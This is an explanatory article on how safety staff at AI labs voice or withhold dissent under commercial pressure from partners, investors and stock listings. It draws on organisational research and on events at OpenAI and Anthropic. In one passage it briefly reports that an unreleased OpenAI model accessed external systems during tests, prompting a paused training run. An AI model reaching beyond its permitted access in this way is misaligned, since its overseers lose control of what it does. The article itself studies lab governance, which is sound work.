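# Dissent by safety staff at AI labs under outside commercial pressure

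## What counts as dissent at an AI lab?

The labs that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety staff to work out whether those models are safe to release. These staff test models for dangerous abilities, do alignment work (training a model to behave as its makers intend), monitor models in use and set conditions for release. The labs also depend on cloud providers that rent them data centres and often resell their models, investors that put up capital, customers that pay for access, and business partners that build the models into their own products. One company can play several of these roles, as Microsoft has for OpenAI. Sometimes one of these outside commercial parties wants something that a member of the safety staff judges unsafe, and that employee has to decide whether to object, and to whom.

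Suppose a researcher tests new models for their usefulness in making biological weapons. A cloud provider wants to announce the lab's next model at its own conference in two weeks. The researcher has finished half of the planned tests, and the results so far are worrying. The options run roughly from the least confrontational to the most:

| What the researcher does | Who hears the concern | Usual term |
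| --- | --- | --- |
| Files the results without comment | Nobody | Silence |
| Grumbles to a colleague, or at home | People who cannot move the date | Latent or displaced dissent |
| Asks in a launch meeting whether two weeks is enough | The team and its manager | Voice |
| Objects in writing, with the test results attached | The manager, and whoever reads the file later | Voice; principled dissent if the ground is that the launch is wrong |
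| Goes over the manager's head | A skip-level leader, two or more levels up | Voice; on a wide definition, internal whistleblowing |
| Openly refuses to sign off | Everyone in the release review | Principled resistance |
| Writes to the board | Directors | Internal whistleblowing |
| Goes to a regulator | Officials outside the lab | External whistleblowing |
| Resigns | Depends on what the researcher says on leaving | Exit |

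The researcher can combine these or take them in another order. Most of the terms come from organisational research that predates the AI industry by decades, and some fit a lab better than others.

### Exit, voice and silence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two basic ways people respond when a firm, a political party or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can press someone to put things right (voice). Exit is quick and impersonal, as when a shopper changes brands and the firm's sales fall. Voice takes time, can bring reprisals, and often achieves little until several people join in. Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is the attachment that holds members back from leaving and so gives voice time to work. People who stay still benefit from being able to leave, because managers have a reason to listen to someone they could lose. But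 Hirschman argued that when exit is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation loses its best critics.

The book's argument about organisations whose output reaches everybody fits AI labs unusually well. A shopper can escape a bad product by changing brands, but a researcher who quits over an unsafe model still lives in a world with that model in it. This gives safety staff a better reason than most employees have to stay and argue. It can also keep people in their jobs long after their arguments have stopped working. Hirschman's example was the officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but did not resign from the Johnson administration.

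Voice is used here in a narrower sense, to mean telling someone with power to act about a problem at work. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern, so a tester who did not notice a danger is not silent about it. Exit means any departure from the organisation, with or without a public explanation. An employee can combine exit and voice by describing the danger in a resignation letter.

### Dissent on principle

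Employee voice includes complaints about matters as minor as parking. In *Principled organizational dissent*, Graham (1986) described a narrower category, efforts by employees to protest or change a practice because it violates their conscience. In Graham's theory, whether an employee who sees such a practice acts depends on how serious it seems, how responsible the employee feels for responding, and whether a response seems feasible, given its possible benefits and drawbacks.

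The researcher with two weeks to go has about as much responsibility as anyone could, since finding this danger is their job. Seriousness is harder to judge, because the harm is a forecast and a colleague could be less worried by the same unfinished tests. The cloud provider's involvement reduces feasibility, because a launch date that two companies have agreed on is harder to move than one that a single manager picked.

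The communication scholar Jeffrey Kassing made a related distinction between principled dissent and dissent for personal advantage. Helens-Hart illustrates it with everyday cases in the textbook chapter *Organizational Dissent*. A worker who keeps getting bad shifts has a personal complaint. If managers give the bad shifts to everyone of a certain background, the same complaint becomes one of principle. Dissent at a lab can have both motives. A tester who says two weeks is too short for testing may be worried about weapons and also about working through two weekends, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each worry counts.

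Kassing also sorted dissent by audience. Articulated dissent goes to people who can change something, latent dissent to colleagues who cannot, and displaced dissent to friends and family. Helens-Hart reports that the best-regarded tactics are appealing to evidence, proposing a solution, and raising the issue jointly with other employees. The researcher might, for example, propose a release to a small group of vetted users while the tests finish. Going over a manager's head, threatening to resign and repeating the complaint are less well regarded. The higher leader may pass the matter back down, and a threat to resign is persuasive only from someone the organisation would struggle to replace. This ranking comes from ordinary workplaces (the chapter's worked example concerns sports drinks in a hot warehouse), so it is only a starting guess about AI labs.

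### Whistleblowing

The most widely used definition of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). It covers current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act. Some earlier writers had counted only disclosures to outsiders. Near and Miceli included internal ones, partly because nobody had yet shown that the two work differently, and partly because any report of wrongdoing can threaten those in charge. Under their definition, a letter reporting such practices to an AI lab's board counts as whistleblowing.

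They describe the process as four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrongful and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the practice and then whether to punish the person who reported it. Since these last two decisions are separate, a lab could delay a launch and still sideline the researcher who asked for the delay. The cycle can also start again, for example if someone whose internal report didn't stop the practice goes to the press.

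Two conditions in this account are hard to apply at AI labs. The first is that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so a director who uses a formal power to delay a release is not blowing the whistle. The second is that the practice must be illegitimate. For Near and Miceli, an employee who tries to change something the organisation has every right to do is engaged in some other form of dissidence. Management normally has the right to choose a launch date, so a protest against an early launch counts as whistleblowing only if the launch breaks a law, a moral rule or an accepted standard. For most of the industry's short history, few laws applied, and the standards that staff could cite were largely ones the labs had written for themselves.

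### Safety frameworks and release reviews

A safety framework is a published document in which a lab states which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will use. In a release review, people compare a model's results with those standards before launch, and someone decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's standard is its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders examines the safeguards and can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership then decides, so a member of the group cannot stop a launch by refusing to recommend it. The board's Safety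 and Security Committee oversees major releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), has the authority to delay one until the company has resolved the safety concerns. OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release, which gave a commercial partner a place in the review.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was firmer than the current one. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company does not commit to following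 the industry recommendations on its own. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic (2026) also says it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

Near and Miceli expected observers to judge a practice wrongful more readily when it conflicts with the organisation's stated values and when the evidence is unambiguous. In 2024 a researcher at Anthropic could have pointed to a missing safeguard and a promise to pause. Under the 2026 policy some promises are still easy to check, such as the one to keep existing protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are. On other matters the researcher would have to dispute a judgement, in a published Risk Report, that a model's benefits justify its risks. The evidence has also become less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently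 ruling out one of its thresholds, for models that can automate AI research, was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The next month it published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might violate the framework, which helps those who have doubts but aren't ready to allege a violation.

The frameworks keep changing. They have contributed to laws in California, New York and the EU, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to match the Californian and European requirements. In August, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned training run, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during tests.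 eWeek ties the pause to that incident and mentions neither a staff objection nor pressure from a partner, so the pause is not evidence of dissent. The changes also included a rule that a flagged process halts if safety and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who let a process halt under this rule are following procedure. They would depart from it by keeping quiet about a real alert or letting the process continue.

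Much of what safety staff do resembles the work of auditors, ombudsmen and others in "overseer" roles. Near and Miceli noted that people in these roles may have an official duty to report wrongdoing while colleagues press them unofficially to keep quiet. A tester's report that a model fails becomes dissent only when someone with power wants a different finding, or accepts the finding but wants to launch anyway. Silence is also worse in these jobs than in most, because the lab relies on testers to report what they find.

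### Open refusal, leaking and sabotage

Principled resistance means openly refusing, on grounds of conscience, to carry out or approve a decision. A researcher who refuses to sign a release form and explains why leaves the decision with the people already responsible for it. They can overrule the refusal, find another signatory or postpone the launch, and they choose knowing why the researcher objected.

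Sabotage takes the decision away from managers. A researcher who falsified test results so that the model appeared to cross a danger threshold might delay a release as much as open resistance would, perhaps more reliably. But a release review depends on managers being able to trust the tests, and if they discovered one forgery, they would have grounds to discount every later warning, including the true ones. Near and Miceli distinguish whistleblowing from employee deviance, meaning unauthorised acts intended to harm the organisation, such as theft or deliberately restricting output. Sabotage from good motives fits neither category neatly, since the saboteur may believe that the lab will be better off, but its being covert is enough to separate it from resistance.

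Whether a leak counts as whistleblowing depends on what it discloses and whether the recipient can do something about it. Near and Miceli allow for anonymous whistleblowers, so a researcher who secretly sends a journalist proof that the lab broke its own framework can qualify. Passing on the launch date, or the model itself, does not qualify because it discloses no wrongdoing. There is little evidence on covert cases. Martin and Rifkin observe in *The dynamics of employee dissent* that most studies of whistleblowing have concentrated on open, principled dissent.

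### When the objection concerns a partner

Nearly all of this would also apply to a researcher whose own chief executive had picked the launch date. When a cloud provider is behind the date, it is harder to tell whether the lab controls the practice the researcher objects to. Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing covers practices under the employer's control. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, with its own filters and for its own customers, the dangerous practice may be the provider's, and the lab may have no power to stop it.

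One of Near and Miceli's examples suggests a way round this. An auditor at the US Defense Department reported that a contractor was overcharging for aircraft parts, and then alleged that the department had transferred him against his will. The contractor did the overcharging, but the department presumably had a say in whether to keep paying. A safety researcher can likewise object to the lab's decision to hand over the model, or to keep supplying it, rather than to the provider's use of it. How much this achieves depends on what the lab has already promised by contract. The example also shows that the danger to a dissenter can come from their own employer, since the auditor's alleged punishment came from the department even though the wrongdoer was an outside firm.

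A boss who receives an ordinary complaint can usually fix the problem. Here the manager may agree with the researcher but be unable to act, because the people who could act work for the provider. The researcher has no reporting line there and may have a duty of confidentiality. The manager may also have promised the date personally, or answer to an executive who did, in which case a warning about the model also threatens a deal.

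Managers under commercial pressure to launch have a serious argument for going ahead. Anthropic used a version of it to explain its 2026 rewrite, saying that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace. In the commercial version, a provider that cannot have the lab's model in two weeks will promote a rival's instead. A safety researcher can reply that this would excuse almost any launch, and that a month's delay is far from leaving the market. Test results cannot settle this dispute because it is about strategy, where safety staff have less standing than they do on whether a model is dangerous.

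A researcher may not know that a commercial partner is involved. Commercial pressure can reach a testing team as an unexplained date on an internal calendar. Anyone who objects to that date will appear to colleagues and later investigators to be disagreeing with the lab's own leaders, even if a contract with another company set the date.

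## How does outside commercial pressure reach safety staff?

Investors and cloud providers deal with a lab's chief executive, finance department and lawyers. They have little reason to contact its testers, so their wishes usually reach the safety team second-hand.

A partner that holds a copy of the model can release it without waiting for the lab, and the clearest documented case of outside pressure involves such a partner. An investor can make its funding conditional on a decision, and a cloud provider can control the computing power that both research and products need. A planned stock market listing gives everyone at the lab a reason to avoid delays. Large customers can apply pressure through contract terms, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

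### When the partner releases the model itself

Microsoft's licence lets it build OpenAI's models into its own products, including the search engine Bing, and choose when to launch them. The Deployment Safety Board gave OpenAI a say in that choice. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". It gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through the process.

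In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing, without the board's clearance, on users in India who did not know what they were using. The fullest account is a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test.

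Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, briefed its directors for many hours without mentioning the incident in India. As one director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, was leaving the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach", according to a passage of the investigation that Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it "just was kind of completely ignored".

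The employee had bypassed every manager and gone to a director. This was internal whistleblowing by Near and Miceli's definition, if a partner's breach of a joint rule counts as a practice under OpenAI's control. The disclosure succeeded in alerting a director, but there is no public sign that Microsoft was penalized.

Microsoft, the outside party, overrode OpenAI's process when it decided to go ahead. The directors may have been unaware of the test for a different reason. Madhyamam Online reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, while the passage about the briefing implies that Altman knew by the time of the briefing and didn't mention it. Both can be true if he found out between the test and the briefing. In that case, OpenAI's own chief executive had kept the test from the directors, and the employee was going against him as well as Microsoft.

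OpenAI also asked Microsoft to wait on another occasion. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI warned it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers, and that Microsoft went ahead. By this account, OpenAI's managers already shared the worry but had failed to persuade Microsoft.

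Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Until then, an OpenAI employee who described the breach to an outsider would have been contradicting Microsoft's public denial. Semafor had already criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested its chatbot in India.

Users in the Indian test ran into problems. Fortune (2023) describes one named Gupta, who suggested sharing screenshots of a disturbing exchange. The chatbot replied that this was "a futile and desperate attempt". Months later the new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, unsettled a *New York Times* columnist in much the same way. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, responded that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4, but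 Scott's remark is the best defence of the Indian test, since some faults appear only when ordinary people use a system. It supports trying a model on a small public before a large one, though not before the safety board has reviewed it. A board that knew about exchanges like Gupta's could have asked for changes before the wider launch.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued against skipping the review when she testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model in India had posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could rely on others to follow.

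Campbell's point holds even if Microsoft was right that the model was fairly harmless. A review is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a partner that skips it because the danger seems small has assumed the answer. One can object that a review before every limited trial is expensive, and that GPT-4 was weak by later standards. Those would be good reasons for the two companies to agree on an exemption for small trials, but much weaker reasons for one of them to exempt itself.

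Campbell was Musk's witness, but under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers she also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. The jury rejected Musk's suit. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the statute of limitations barred it and that Musk's lawyer planned an appeal. The outcome is therefore not evidence about whether the witnesses were right about safety.

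### Two other disputes about the same board

Some reports confuse the Indian test with a later dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a version of the model that OpenAI released in 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had approved skipping the Deployment Safety Board for this model, and that his statement was incorrect. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume a similar version of events. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because Schizer was asked to assume these events, his answer is not evidence that they happened.

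According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* adds, citing Farrow's account, that she found this out by asking for the paperwork.

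| Episode | What allegedly went wrong | Who allegedly did it | Where the pressure came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Public use of GPT-4 before the joint board cleared it | Microsoft | Outside |
| GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Directors heard that three had approval when one did | Altman | Cannot be traced |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati heard, wrongly, that lawyers had cleared skipping the review | Altman | The lab's own leadership; no outside request is documented |

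The distinction affects what a safety employee could have done. Someone worried about GPT-4 Turbo could have checked with OpenAI's lawyers. Checking within OpenAI could not have settled the Indian case, because Microsoft employees had decided to run the test.

### What investors write into the contract

An investor has the most influence just before it pays. One of the earliest examples comes from 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating its first large investment from Microsoft. The "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter said that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was then a research leader at OpenAI, gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands for the deal. Keeping the clause was the top demand, and Altman agreed.

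As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. In the *New Yorker* passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman does not remember the exchange, and Amodei has led a rival company since leaving, so neither is a neutral witness. Other people can check a contract provision, though, and in this account a colleague confirmed to Altman that it was there.

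Here the outside party is named, and Microsoft obtained a veto it might never use. No model was waiting for release, and nobody asked a tester to hurry. But if a rival had come close to building human-level AI years later, a safety researcher who pointed to the charter could have found out about the veto then. Amodei could object in time only because he was senior enough to read the contract.

The same investigation reports that Holden Karnofsky, a director, opposed OpenAI's conversion to a company that could pay investors capped profits, a plan he thought undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, and a lawyer for the board said his dissent might be "a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate. The minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Karnofsky was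 a director rather than safety staff, and nobody claims that an investor asked for the abstention to be recorded. But if the notes are right, the lawyer's worry shows why a company raising money might prefer not to put an objection in writing, since outsiders could read it and be alarmed.

Microsoft has since expanded its position in OpenAI, investing $10 billion in 2023. Schizer testified in the same trial that the nonprofit gave up significant value in that deal and again in a 2025 recapitalisation, without properly assessing what it got in return. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company and kept rights to its models until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies changed the deal again in April 2026.

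### Computing power

Anthropic depends on several companies for investment and computing. *Anthropic confidentially files to go public* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service in April 2026. Amazon and Google are both large investors in Anthropic. Google also competes with it through the Gemini models, and agreed in October 2025 to supply it with up to a million Google AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

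Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to force a launch. If Amazon threatened to hold back servers over a delayed model, Anthropic could move some of the work to Google or Microsoft. No cloud provider is known to have made such a threat. But Anthropic has to pay for computing whichever supplier it uses. According to IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*, which draws on the company's October 2026 prospectus, one equipment lease requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. That averages $12.5 billion every six months, more than the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion.

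A company with costs like these loses money each week it delays releasing a finished model, so safety staff can feel commercial pressure without anyone at Amazon or Google saying anything. A finance director can work out what a month of further testing would cost, and the safety team then has to justify that cost with a forecast of harm that it may not be able to quantify.

Safety staff also compete with products for the computing power they need for research. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the *New Yorker* that it got between one and two per cent. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's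 co-founder Ilya Sutskever, complained to Murati and was told that the promise had never been realistic. The researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

The evidence does not show that this was a case of pressure from Microsoft. Microsoft supplied much of the computing, but OpenAI's own leaders divided it up, and nobody has shown that Microsoft asked them to favour products. Customer demand may have influenced them, but leaders who cared only about beating Google could have made the same choice.

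When OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Campbell, they asked whether she understood that AI development needed massive computing power, such as the Microsoft deals supplied. According to Piedmont Exedra, she answered that commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Safety staff disagree about whether a lab can make AI safe only by building the most advanced models itself. Those who believe this think safety work depends on a partner's money and servers, so some concessions to the partner are worth making. Others think useful safety research is possible on smaller models, so they may see the same concessions as commercial choices and object to them.

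### A stock market listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 but remains private.

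In the months before a listing, a company's executives have to persuade investors that sales will keep growing, and a postponed model is awkward to explain. After the listing, the company reports its results every quarter, and anyone can see the share price fall on the day of a delay. The pressure also becomes harder to attribute than a demand for an early launch from a single investor, whom staff can name and argue with. Thousands of shareholders make no such demand for a safety researcher to refuse. Executives guess what the market wants and act on the guess. The offering also made thousands of Anthropic's employees millionaires, which gives many of them a personal interest in the share price.

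Amodei addressed this worry on the day of the listing, saying that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise is somewhat useful to safety staff because they can quote it to their managers. But it was easy to make on a day when the company had just raised $81.3 billion, and in early December it is barely two weeks old. It will be tested when addressing a safety concern would make Anthropic miss a forecast.

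Safety may have been only one of OpenAI's reasons for delaying its listing. In September 2026, amid growing public fear about AI catastrophes, Sam Altman ruled out going public that year, as Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. He called it an "ill-advised moment" and said that the company had work to do on safety and alignment. But Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) also reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, though an earlier one was possible. She added that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility, so the company gave up less by waiting than it seemed to. Nothing public connects the delay to an objection from safety staff.

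### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI announced that its directors had dismissed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, a leading safety researcher and joint head of the superalignment team, was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him. Fortune (2026) reports that at the 2026 trial Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman.

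The dismissal put large outside investments at risk. Microsoft had invested $10 billion that year. OpenAI was also arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and that sale was now in doubt. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, began a backup plan almost immediately. The American Bazaar reports that he testified Microsoft was prepared to bring OpenAI's top executives and much of its talent into an organisation it controlled.

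Staff then signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board gave in. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that more than 750 people signed, nearly the whole company. Sutskever signed too. Altman was back within a week.

In Hirschman's terms, the staff used a threat of exit as a form of voice, and Microsoft made the threat believable. Resigning is normally expensive, so a board can hope that most people who threaten to resign will stay. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models, and its job offer meant the staff could leave together and continue much the same work. The board could then not keep its decision without losing the staff the company depended on, and Microsoft did not have to persuade any safety researcher that the board was wrong.

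Employees ended up on the same side as the investors and against the safety-minded board, but their shares may not have been the reason. Personal loyalty to Altman would have produced the same letter, and so would anger at a board that explained itself badly. Some may also have signed because most of their team had, and leaving their own names off would have taken some courage. Nearly everyone signed, so there are few non-signatories to compare with the signatories. Measuring the effect of the share sale would require matching signatures with shareholdings and checking whether people with little to sell were slower to sign.

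A signature on the letter is weak evidence of the signer's views. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had spent weeks assembling the case against Altman, and nothing in his explanation suggests that he had come to trust Altman. Other safety staff could have signed for a similar reason. If the company collapsed into Microsoft, they would be working for the outside commercial party, with no nonprofit board above them. Even someone who feared commercial pressure more than anything could have signed to prevent that.

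Signing the letter also did not require anyone to approve an unsafe model. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and had not pointed to a particular release it wanted to stop. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how the same people would have acted if Microsoft had demanded an early launch and the board had refused.

The effect on oversight is easier to establish than the motives. Nadella and other Microsoft executives texted with Altman about board candidates while the board's future was still undecided. GeekWire reports that Nadella acknowledged objecting to two of them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Campbell, who was at OpenAI throughout, testified that she worried the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. McCauley, the director an employee had taken aside about India, resigned that month.

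## Why do employees who see a danger stay silent?

The OpenAI employee who asked Tasha McCauley about the Indian test spoke up when most people in a comparable position stay silent. In a 1980 survey, 70 per cent of US federal employees who claimed direct knowledge of fraud, waste or abuse had reported it to nobody, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

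People who explain their silence usually mention fear that speaking up will hurt them, a belief that it will change nothing, or both. The two call for different remedies. A promise of protection may reassure a frightened tester, but it does little for one who thinks another company has already decided the launch date.

### What people are afraid of

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time MBA students at one university who worked full-time in fields such as consulting, finance, advertising and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) could remember feeling unable to tell someone above them about an issue they thought was important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

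| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 who gave it |
| --- | --- |
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Upsetting, embarrassing or harming someone else | 20% |

Most interviewees gave more than one reason. Many also mentioned circumstances such as their own inexperience or low rank (32.5 per cent) and a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation (30 per cent).

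Fear of formal punishment ranked below two fears about what other people would think. Milliken and her co-authors suggest that these two fears are partly practical. Colleagues who hear that someone is a troublemaker trust that person less and leave them out of discussions. The person then struggles to get cooperation, does the job less well, and misses promotions for what looks like poor performance. Safety testers are exposed to this because they depend on other teams to give them early access to a model and explain how it works. If those teams come to see a tester as the person who holds up launches, they may share less and share it later. A rule against dismissing dissenters would not prevent this, because it can happen without a manager punishing anyone.

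The 85 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how many safety researchers would withhold a worrying test result, especially as reporting such results is their job. The interviewees were fairly young and were recalling past events. The topic they most often avoided was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and only 20 per cent mentioned an ethical or fairness issue.

### Why futility ranks higher in government surveys

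A 1980 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the US agency that protects the federal civil service from abuses such as reprisal, drew replies from 8,592 employees in 15 departments and agencies. Among those who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it, 53 per cent said one reason was that nothing would be done, and 19 per cent cited fear of reprisal.

The board asked again in 1983. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (1992), a fact sheet from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that 69 per cent had not reported what they knew. Of these, 53 per cent stayed silent because they thought nothing would be done and 37 per cent because they feared reprisal. Fear of reprisal seems to have almost doubled in under three years, but the board had reworked its questions and sampled senior staff more heavily, which may explain some of the rise. The most common reason in both surveys was the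 belief that nothing would be done.

The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) used a 2010 survey with more than 40,000 respondents. It asked everyone, including people who had seen no wrongdoing, what would affect a decision to report some. These were among the concerns that respondents said would matter to some or a great extent:

| Concern | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
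| Whether they had sufficient proof | 74% |
| Nothing *would* be done to stop it | 54% |
| Nothing *could* be done to stop it | 41% |
| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |
| Someone else had already reported it | 34% |
| Looking disloyal | 32% |

The top concern was doubt about the evidence, not fear or futility. A commercial deadline can create this doubt among safety staff. If a cloud provider's conference leaves time for only half of the planned tests, the tester has less evidence than a normal schedule would have produced and may stay silent for that reason, even if nobody has made a threat.

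Some employees stay silent because they have a low opinion of management and think nothing would be done. But even an employee who trusts the manager completely may see no point in speaking if nothing could be done because the decision belongs to someone else. Outside commercial pressure tends to produce this second belief, which is sometimes correct. When Microsoft went ahead with Bing after OpenAI had asked it to wait, an OpenAI tester could have persuaded every manager at OpenAI without delaying the launch.

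The ranking may understate fear. Futility is more comfortable to admit, because it puts the blame on management. Federal employees also have legal protections against reprisal that many private employees lack, so they may be less afraid than staff at a start-up. Even so, about 36 per cent of people in the 2010 survey whose reports had been traced to them said they had experienced reprisal or a threat of it. A later survey by the board found that perceptions of reprisal for whistleblowing had risen from 8.1 per cent in 2010 to 14.3 per cent in 2016, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

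The surveys also show that much dissent goes to people who can do little about it. In 2010, 35 per cent of those who had seen wrongdoing told nobody. Only a third told their immediate supervisor, and slightly more told a co-worker.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can become a property of a whole organisation. In their account, as Milliken and colleagues summarise it, employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or useless, and this belief can spread from one topic to many. They expected this to happen more in centralised organisations and where managers differ demographically from the people below them. Silence can also persist because staff who never hear anyone raise a problem never see one fixed as a result, and they may slip into a kind of learned helplessness.

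The 2003 interviews fit this account. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to be careful from their own experience, others from watching what happened to someone else. One woman at a financial firm had heard that a colleague who raised an issue was told to expect nothing more, and concluded that she would get nowhere either.

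One failed complaint can discourage many other people from complaining. Jan Leike's complaint about his team's computing power, which OpenAI's own leaders had allocated, could have had this effect. A junior researcher who heard how it ended could reasonably have decided that if the head of the team couldn't get the company to keep a public promise, a smaller complaint was not worth making.

In a 2011 paper, James Detert and Amy Edmondson described employees' unspoken rules about speaking up, which they called implicit voice theories. The rules included not speaking without solid data or a solution, not going over the boss's head, and not embarrassing the boss in front of others. People also tend to assume that a manager will take criticism of a project personally, and that speaking up will harm their own careers. They can hold these beliefs even about a manager who has never punished anyone.

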